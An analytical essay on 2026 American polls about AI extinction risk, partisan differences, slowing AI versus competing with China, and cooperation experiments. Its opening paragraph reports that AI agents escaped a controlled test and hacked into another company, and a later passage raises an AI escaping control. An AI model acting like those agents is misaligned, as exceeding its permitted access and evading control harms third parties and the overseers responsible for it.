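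AI was in the news at the time. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he thought AI might wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Explicit warnings changed people's opinions straight away in the reading experiment, so polls from these weeks may reflect a temporary rise in fear.

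### Six polls and what they asked

The London firm Public First began a poll for Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results. CBS News and the polling company YouGov followed within days (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). The next poll came from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026)). Quinnipiac University released its own at the end of the month (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a list of possible harms, including extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

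The table also includes an early-summer poll of registered voters, taken before most of this news (The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026)). The descriptions of the questions come from the pollsters or from news reports.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | The Argument |
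| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | The Blaze |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do | CBS News |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |
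| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, adults nationwide | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

AP-NORC and Ipsos used probability-based panels, meaning they invited randomly chosen people to join. Politico's poll was an online survey. How people are recruited can change results by several points, as it did in the AIMS comparison with Prolific, so small differences between rows mean little.

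### Why "concerned", "moderate risk" and "high risk" give different totals

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and ABC's 33 per cent can both be right. Concern is a feeling, and Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who thinks there is one chance in fifty that AI will threaten human survival may well be concerned about it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, but would probably not call the risk high.

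None of the questions, as reported, mentioned a probability or a date. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, The Straits Times reports. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent could tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and Politico that the risk was moderate. They might tell ABC that the risk was high, because 10 per cent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. But they could not reasonably tell The Argument that extinction was likely.

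Politico's poll shows how much depends on where a reader draws the line. Its total is 17 per cent for people who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 37 per cent if those who see a significant risk are added, and

17 + 20 + 26 = 63 per cent

if "moderate" counts too. Landymore uses the last of these totals, rounded up to two thirds, to claim that most Americans are "terrified". Moderate is an odd word for a risk that terrifies someone. Another 22 per cent thought the risk was very small or did not exist.

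The polls agree much more closely if we count only the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent were very concerned, Politico that 37 per cent saw at least a significant risk, and ABC that 33 per cent saw a high one. The questions differ, so these may not be the same sort of people, but between a third and two fifths of Americans seem to take the possibility of extinction very seriously. Roughly as many others worry about it less strongly.

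The other questions in a list may also affect the answers. ABC asked about extinction along with more familiar dangers, and 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that many jobs would disappear, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 per cent that economic inequality would increase. Extinction may seem remote next to hacking, which AI had already done that summer. An experimenter could check this by asking half of the sample about extinction alone.

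The word "AI" may itself affect how people answer. In a separate survey, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and only 41 per cent were (14 per cent of all respondents were very concerned). Respondents might have been thinking of nuclear weapons, or of nothing in particular. The difference from Quinnipiac's 73 per cent can't be attributed to any one word, because YouGov's "will cause" is also a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten".

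### Whether fear grew during 2026

A Reuters/Ipsos poll had already found in May 2023 that 61 per cent of 4,415 American adults thought AI threatened humanity's future (The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023)). Politico's figure three years later was similar, at 63 per cent, but the two polls' questions differ too much to show that opinion stayed the same.

Polls that repeat a question show the trend better. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from a year earlier (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)). In September the figure was 53 per cent, so a summer of alarming news had no visible effect on it. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September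 sample was 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could be chance.

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast shows no clear trend. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February, YouGov (2026) at 71 per cent in May, and AP-NORC's poll at 64 per cent in September. Pew recorded 16 per cent as not sure, while YouGov's three answers about pace added up to 100 per cent, which may explain much of the difference between the Pew and YouGov figures.

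YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) nevertheless describes concern as rising quickly, based on a poll run with the Economist on 18–21 September. The news may have affected how serious AI's dangers seemed to people without changing what they expected from AI in their own lives, since warnings about rogue agents have little to do with whether a chatbot is useful at work.

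### Differences between the parties

In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But CBS reports that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". The table shows the differences in several polls. Politico sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote instead of by party.

| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
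|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| High risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, October) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI development should pause (The Blaze, September) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Blaze, September) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (The Blaze, September) | 17% | 17% | 0 |

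The 72 and 61 per cent come from adding up The Blaze's rounded figures. Landymore gives 70 and 60 for the same poll.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans in the ABC poll is too large to be a sampling error. ABC put some questions to only half of its sample. Even if this was one of them, and each party made up 30 per cent of that half, the margin of error on the gap would be between six and seven points.

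But party is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Most people in each party did not say that the risk of extinction was high, so the best guess about a stranger's answer is the same for either party. If there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, party explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in answers about extinction, and about 6 per cent in answers to the YouGov question, which has the widest gap in the table. CBS found a clearer link with expectations about jobs, as people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

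Republicans and Democrats also mostly lean the same way. In all, 54 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats told ABC that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. A July report by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describes AI as an issue that isn't polarised, though it found partisan differences in trust in scientists. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

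Which party worries more about AI has changed before and could change again. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Donald Trump agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's voters. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Both times, the party that did not hold the White House worried more, perhaps because people trust their own side's president to keep a dangerous technology under control. Two comparisons can't establish that explanation, but if it is correct, the partisan gap reflects a form of group identity that has nothing to do with machines.

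Republicans may also have followed Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development. In May, YouGov found that 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the share of Democrats was almost the same, but the share of Republicans was 14 points lower. The two pollsters asked different panels, so this is only weak evidence that Republican opinion changed over the summer.

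Sixty-five per cent of adults under 30 told ABC that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Yet in YouGov's May poll, young adults were more likely than older ones both to believe that AI would bring economic gains for everyone and to fear for jobs they depend on. CBS could reasonably conclude that age doesn't neatly divide people into optimists and pessimists.

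### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Most Americans in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI to be competitive, and had to do so faster than China. They also wanted to slow AI development down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

When pollsters make people choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC had people rate each aim separately. About eight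 in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans put more weight on competition than Democrats did.

These questions make caution sound as if it has few drawbacks, though. Hardly anyone is against developing AI "responsibly", and a person can choose that answer while assuming that America will stay ahead anyway. A harder question would be whether the United States should slow down even if China overtook it. Quinnipiac's poll comes closest to including a drawback, but only that of delay, with 86 per cent supporting making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

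How many people say they want to stop AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, and 47 per cent chose it, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Some of Politico's 48 per cent would probably have accepted a slowdown if the poll had offered one. In Reuters/Ipsos's poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

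Wanting both a slower pace and a lead over China isn't necessarily inconsistent, because America could keep its lead if both countries slowed down together. But that would require an agreement, and Americans are divided about working with other governments. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May how the country should regulate AI, 51 per cent preferred to coordinate with other countries and 49 per cent preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. Coordination would best reconcile the two popular wishes, but it divides the public more evenly, and more along party lines, than either wish does.

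All of these polls surveyed Americans, so they can't show whether people in China also want AI to slow down, or whether Europeans, whose countries are not leading the race, worry less about losing it. A Chinese poll that asked the Reuters/Ipsos question with the countries reversed would be especially useful, because people in each country may support caution only if they expect the other country to be cautious too.

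### Bad for society, bad for me

One sign of public complacency about AI might be that people see it as someone else's problem. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, while 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. This gap is consistent with complacency, but it is narrow, and almost half of the public still expects to be worse off. The AIMS survey found a wider gap in 2023 between the share of people who thought AI might harm future generations and the share who thought it might harm them.

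A gap like this can also be sensible. Ines, who translates faster with the chatbot but has seen what it did to Karl's contracts, could honestly say that AI is good for her and bad for society. A retired person might fear for the job market without having a job to lose. Republicans in the ABC poll came close to this position, with 57 per cent calling AI good for them personally but only 51 per cent calling it good for society.

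The comparison can't show whether people are complacent about extinction. Someone who believes AI will kill everyone can't also expect it to be good for them, except in the years before that happens. ABC's two questions were about AI in general, and people probably answered them with work, school and the internet in mind.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

The Argument's poll is a more direct test. Although 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. 25 per cent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name it.

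Those figures imply something stranger. If 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent did so without making AI a priority, only about 2 per cent did both. That is about 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely:

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.07.

Among the other 73 per cent of voters, about 5 per cent named AI, or about 4 per cent of all voters. Both numbers are rough because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity were apparently hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a political priority. Either they don't quite believe what they told the pollster, or they don't connect the belief with voting.

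Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The poll offers some support for this view, because voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose it in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

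The November elections showed the same pattern. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). The remaining three in ten or so were split among all other issues, including immigration and AI. But more than half of voters said that AI data centres, the buildings full of computers that run these systems, were a major factor in their vote (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). A noisy building nearby is easier to vote against than extinction, and large majorities opposed having a data centre in their own community. The opponents included people who thought AI did more harm than good.

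Asking people for their top issues also hides some worry about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told a reporter that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. If asked for his top issue, he might say "the economy".

People rank AI much higher when they rate their fears than when they choose the most important issues. They can fear any number of things at once but can name only one or two top issues. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that Chapman University in California asked 1,221 American adults in April how afraid they were of a long list of things. Corrupt officials came first, with 61.1 per cent afraid or very afraid. AI harming politics came third, at 51.9 per cent, and AI harming the economy came seventh, at 49.7 per cent. This was the first time AI had reached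 the top ten, but it was also the first time the survey had asked specifically about AI, so the ranking can't show that the fear is new.

It is therefore too harsh to say that The Argument's voters "don't care". The precautions open to them are mostly political, and the public wants a good deal of regulation. Besides the 86 per cent who want safety standards, 91 per cent told Quinnipiac that it was important for the country to set guardrails for AI. But wanting a law takes no effort, and a politician who ignored the 86 per cent would lose few votes if most of them were voting on the price of groceries. Public demand for caution looks broad but shallow.

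This shallowness comes partly from how little some people have thought about the subject. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with some frequency. By September 2026, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so interest may have grown. Others may have thought about it and concluded they are powerless. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," said Theusch. Feeling powerless is a different problem from complacency, and reassuring or frightening him wouldn't solve it.

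### Whether the polls measure anthropomorphism or group identity

Theusch also said that people relate to *Terminator*, a film in which, as he put it, the robots came back and killed everybody. But the pollsters did not ask whether AI has intentions or feelings, so the 73 per cent figure does not show that people see AI as a person with hostile intentions. People who fear extinction could give the same answer whether they picture a vengeful robot, a program without feelings that follows a badly chosen goal, or a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a weapon.

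The pollsters also did not measure panhumanism or identity threat. Party is a group identity, but it divides humans from each other and does not indicate whether AI makes anyone feel closer to humanity. Fox's question about working with other countries is about policy, and a voter could want an agreement with China out of fear instead of fellow feeling. In June, 72 per cent of Americans agreed that AI threatens human connection and authentic relationships (Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026)). They may have felt that machines are taking away something distinctively human, but a parent worried about a teenager's phone use could equally have agreed.

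In the Chapman survey, 46 per cent of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. Replika users who felt closer to their chatbot also found AI less threatening. Neither finding shows whether familiarity or lower fear came first, as Gazzetta points out about the Chapman figures. Familiarity may reduce fear, or people may avoid chatbots because they already fear them.

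The national AIMS survey already covers mind perception and perceived threat. Pollsters could add one of the extinction questions and the overlapping circles that psychologists use to measure how close people feel to humanity. The answers would show whether the people who see the most agency in AI also fear it most, and whether people who fear AI more feel closer to other humans.

Many Americans see other people as a greater threat than AI itself, which raises doubts about the idea that AI is an outsider that unites everyone. Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS asked about the two separately and found that most people worried about both, but more about people. Quinnipiac also found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

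## Party, nation and the step from worry to joint action

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and a company that does so may lose its customers. People can therefore fail to act even when they share a worry and agree on what would help.

### A game with two nations

Two nations have three players each, and every player has one token. A player can keep her token, which is worth 1 to her. She can put it in a national pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the three members of her nation. Or she can put it in a world pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six players. A token in the national pool therefore gives each member of the nation 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67, and a token in the world pool gives every player 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.

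| Where the token goes | Return to the player | Return to her nation | Return to all six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| National pool | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| World pool | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Keeping the token is best for the player, putting it in the national pool is best for her nation, and putting it in the world pool is best for everyone together. Each player gets 1 if all six keep their tokens, 2 if they all use their national pools, and 3 if they all use the world pool.

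Loyalty to one's nation is enough to raise each player's payoff from 1 to 2, but it prevents the players from reaching 3. Suppose one nation puts all its tokens in the world pool and the other puts all its tokens in its national pool. Members of the second nation get 2 from their own pool and 1.5 from the world pool, or 3.5 in total, while members of the first get only 1.5. If both nations choose their national pools, everyone gets 2. Each nation therefore does better with its national pool whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a player who is sure her partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too, but here a nation does better with its national pool even if it is sure the other will choose the world pool.

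A wider sense of "us" can change the choice. Suppose Karl plays the game and values a gain to someone else half as much as a gain to himself. If he cares only about his two compatriots, a token in the national pool is worth about 1.33 to him, and one in the world pool is worth

0.5 + (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.

He gives to his nation. If he cares equally about all five other players, the national pool is still worth 1.33, but the world pool is now worth

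0.5 + (5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.75.

He cares no more about each person than before, but he cares about more people.

Fear can change the choice even without concern for people in other nations. The more dangerous AI is, the more everyone gains from restraint, which is like multiplying the world pool by a larger number. If the experimenter multiplied it by 5, a token there would return 2.5 to the player's nation, compared with 2 from the national pool. A government that cared only about its own citizens would then choose the world pool. But the player would get back only 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83, so she would still do better to keep her token. Similarly, a government that was worried enough might want to slow AI down even if its rival didn't, while each company in the country still preferred to carry on.

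### Experiments with a world pool

In *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009), Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues studied a similar choice with real money. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person had ten tokens, each worth the equivalent of 50 US cents, to divide between a personal account, a local account and a world account. The local account doubled the tokens and divided them among four people from the same area. The world account tripled them and divided them among 12 people, four from each of three countries. Each token a person contributed therefore returned 1 token to her from the personal account, 0.5 from the local account and 0.25 from the world account.

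*Globalization and human cooperation* examines whether globalisation makes people more cosmopolitan or drives them back to traditional loyalties. It reports that the more globalised a country or individual was, the more people gave to the world account relative to the local one. A 2011 paper by the same team, *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, reports that people who identified more with the world as a whole gave more to the world account, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they expected others to give.

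In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) reanalysed the data and estimated that the people who identified most strongly with the world gave it 1.77 tokens more than those who identified with it least (95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 2.55). That is nearly a fifth of their tokens, but it is the difference between the two extremes of identification. Identifying with their nation or local area made no clear difference to what people gave the world.

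In two separate decisions, people with the strongest global identity also gave 1.34 tokens more to a local account and 1.28 more to a national one, so feeling close to humanity apparently doesn't require caring less about people nearby. Global identity was associated with giving to the world in five of the six countries, but not in Russia.

People with a strong global identity also expected others to give more, and this expectation statistically accounted for 40 per cent of their extra giving to the world. However, they overestimated giving by people in other countries more than other participants did. This mistake cost them at most a few dollars in the experiment, but a government that wrongly expected a rival to slow down could lose much more.

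These results don't prove that global identity causes generosity. The researchers did not randomise identity, and they measured it after the game, when giving tokens to the world might have made participants feel closer to it. *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, a later two-country experiment, found the association again, but global identity, local identity, income and country together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in giving.

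### When people can help a smaller group instead

Being able to help a smaller group can draw people away from cooperating with everyone. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) put online participants in groups of six, each split into two local groups of three. In every round, each player had a coin to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in the global pot, everyone received two coins. If at least two members of a local group invested in their local pot, all three received two coins.

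Players invested in the global pot 68.1 per cent of the time when it was their only investment option, but 44.7 per cent of the time when they could also invest in a local pot. They kept their coins about as often in both cases, so local investment mainly replaced global investment. Raising the global reward from 2 coins to 2.5 increased global investment to 60.7 per cent.

The local option also seemed to make the other local group feel more distant. Before the first round, players dragged a circle labelled "Me" towards a circle for each group, and the researchers converted the distance into a closeness score from 0 to 100. Closeness to the other local group averaged 62.6 when only global investment was possible and 47.2 when players could also invest locally on the same terms, even though both groups were invented. This exploratory analysis suggests that the choices people face may lead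 them to see others as outsiders, as well as the other way round.

Players who felt closer to the global group than to their local group were more likely to invest globally in the first round. Meeting the global target also made players identify more with the global group. Successful cooperation may therefore help create a shared identity, so people may not need one before they start to cooperate.

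### How a slowdown in AI differs from the games

Contributing to the world account was probably easier than accepting an AI slowdown would be. In the game Buchan's team ran, the alternative to giving to the world was giving to one's own area, so participants did not have to choose between the world and their nation. That choice matters most for an agreement between the United States and China. Participants also did not know which other countries were involved. An American might share a few tokens with unnamed foreigners but refuse to give up a lead over China.

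The participants also knew that the world account would triple their tokens, whereas people disagree about what an AI slowdown would achieve. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone will see restraint as a large gain, while someone who expects AI to cure cancer may see it as a loss.

A slowdown may also need almost everyone to take part. The groups studied by Pilgrim and colleagues could reach the global target even if two players kept their coins, but a single leading AI developer that carried on might create the danger the others had given up profits to avoid. Governments would also have to find a way to check each other's computers, whereas experimenters can count coins. And unlike the players, most people who worry about AI can only put pressure on the companies and governments that decide how fast to develop it.

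### The "race with China"

People who describe AI as a race with China make acting together as a nation seem like the only alternative to losing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing restricts regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style rules.

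People talk this way out of self-interest as well as patriotism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that some people sincerely believe in the race, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or a return on their investments. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

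*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 paper from Oxford's Governance of AI Program (GovAI), tested how such messages affect the public. The researchers told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short articles. The first was nationalist and quoted a security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

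Only the article with Musk clearly changed opinions. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27 per cent. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because participants had already read about an arms race. The appeal to common humanity also had little effect, which counts against the idea that people will cooperate once reminded of what they share. But each article had a different messenger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of Musk. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

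Participants did not treat competition and cooperation as opposites. Their answers on investing in military AI and on working with China had almost no correlation (−0.05), even though the questions mentioned the drawbacks of each. The wish to slow AI down while staying ahead of China, which CBS found in 2026, evidently existed before then.

Voters may still choose caution when a pollster tells them about a possible downside. Most respondents in Change Research's April poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters. In June, they were also more likely than Democrats to tell Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was important.

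Fear of AI doesn't always lead people to want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, and found that those who thought AI riskier were more supportive of military AI, contrary to its hypothesis. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it before someone else's does. If so, warnings meant to stop an AI arms race could speed it up.

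### Whether voters follow party leaders

Republicans appeared to become less worried about the speed of AI over the summer of 2026. They may have been responding to Donald Trump's opposition to a slowdown, but voters who already agreed with him could have produced the same pattern.

Trump's position has also varied. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that he had begun with light regulation to beat China but was reportedly considering government oversight of new models. If Republicans take their views from him, their support for regulation should rise and fall with such reports. An experimenter could test this by telling some Republicans that Trump supported oversight and others that he opposed it, quoting his real statements to each group, and then comparing the groups' support for regulation.

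*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others read about deceptive uses by Republicans. The design makes it possible to test for a related kind of loyalty, in which people discount information that makes their own party look bad. This is a different question from whether voters follow a leader on AI policy, since someone may forgive a candidate for a faked video without adopting his opinions about superintelligence.

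### Who delivers the warning

People may also decide how much to worry by whether "people like me" are worried. On this view, warnings about AI persuade fewer people because most of the messengers are men with technical jobs, and a more varied group would persuade more.

Women are usually reported to be more concerned about AI than men, although the people warning about its risks are mostly men. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also found that women were more supportive than men of slowing AI down, and especially of banning its most advanced forms. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that men care more than women about American dominance in AI.

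The reply refutes the idea that people worry only when someone of their own sex does, but women might still be even more concerned if more women delivered the warnings. "People like me" also need not mean people of the same sex. Karl might ignore a famous computer scientist but listen to another translator who had lost her contracts.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effects on the environment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation, but it made little difference whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. This comparison is a weak test of whether people respond more to messengers like themselves, because most people are neither scientists nor journalists. The messenger may also matter more when the subject is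 extinction.

Famous signatories may draw attention to a warning without persuading people to act on it. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by leading scientists and company executives. Trippenbach and colleagues say it attracted more attention than any other effort of its kind, but they find little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI.

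### Trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

Rules can solve the problem in the token game by making everyone contribute, so support for regulation may depend on whether people trust those who would make the rules. Bullock and colleagues examined this using answers from the 2023 AIMS supplement. They combined three questions about slowing AI development into one score and three about bans into another, then estimated how well perceived risk and three kinds of trust predicted each score, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, income and politics.

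| Predictor, from Bullock and colleagues | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Each figure is the predicted change in support, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The standard deviation of support for slowing AI was 1.56 points on a seven-point scale, so for perceived risk the predicted change is

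0.49 × 1.56 = 0.76 points.

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for regulation. Demographic traits and exposure to AI explained 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 per cent. But the survey can't show that fear leads people to want regulation, because someone who already dislikes AI companies may call AI dangerous and support any limit on it.

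Bullock and colleagues write in their abstract that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when the researchers compare people with similar levels of trust in AI and its makers. Before that adjustment, their score for trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05), and people who gave a higher rating when asked directly how much they trusted governments were *less* supportive of slowing it (−0.28). People who trust governments tend to trust AI and its makers too, and those who do are less interested in regulation.

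Two of the three questions in the trust score also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A person can believe governments have that power without trusting them at all. So the positive result may mean that people support rules more when they think someone can enforce them, as one would expect from the token game.

A later survey in seven countries confirms only part of this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but that trust in government, trust in technology firms and political ideology made no clear difference. The survey question was whether AI needs regulation in general, which is a milder measure than a ban.

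### The employees' letter

Two events in 2026 show how hard it is to tell a shared identity from a shared interest. One was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by employees of competing AI companies. Its title refers to controlling how fast companies develop the most advanced AI systems.

Group identity could explain why people signed a letter with their rivals. In the common in-group identity model, the larger group they identified with might be AI researchers or all of humanity. Researchers at rival companies may have studied together and may worry about the same technical problems, so the letter could reflect loyalty to a profession without any panhumanism.

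Self-interest could explain much of it too. An employee who asks only her own company to slow down is asking her colleagues to give up business to competitors. If every company slows down, none falls behind, and any shares she owns are safer. A company in the lead might gain if a slowdown stopped others from catching up. Employees are also harder to punish when many sign together. And an engineer who thinks AI may kill her has a selfish reason to want a slowdown.

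An employee could also sign out of loyalty to her company. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a joint slowdown, so an Anthropic employee who supported one was also agreeing with her boss. Signatures from employees at companies whose leaders opposed a slowdown would be better evidence of a bond that extends across companies.

Researchers could ask employees, whether or not they signed, how close they feel to their company, their profession and humanity, and how much money they would lose in a slowdown. They could also ask whether employees would still support a slowdown if their own company had to go first. People who act mainly from commercial interest should change their minds more often than people who put humanity first. A signature alone can't distinguish the two groups, because people give up much less by signing than they would in a slowdown.

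### The US–China dialogue

The other event was an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

National interest explains this more easily than a common identity. An AI system that escaped control in one country could do damage in the other, so each government benefits from early warning even if it cares nothing for the other's citizens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. In the token game, this would be like a world pool with a multiplier above 4, where giving to the world is also best for the nation. Talking also requires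 a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, because each government can keep developing AI as fast as it likes while it finds out what the other is doing.

The two governments may also have had commercial reasons for agreeing to discuss AI. They were negotiating over trade, and the agreement could have made a deal on other matters easier to reach. American companies that want to sell chips or software to China would gain from better relations whether or not the dialogue made AI safer.

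Group identity may matter more to whether voters at home accept the talks. In May, most Republicans told Fox News that they preferred the United States to regulate AI on its own. They may accept talks with China more readily under a Republican president than under a Democratic one, though showing this would require a poll that randomly varied which president it named. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that Chinese respondents preferred national rules for AI and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones. Support for international rules therefore seems weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

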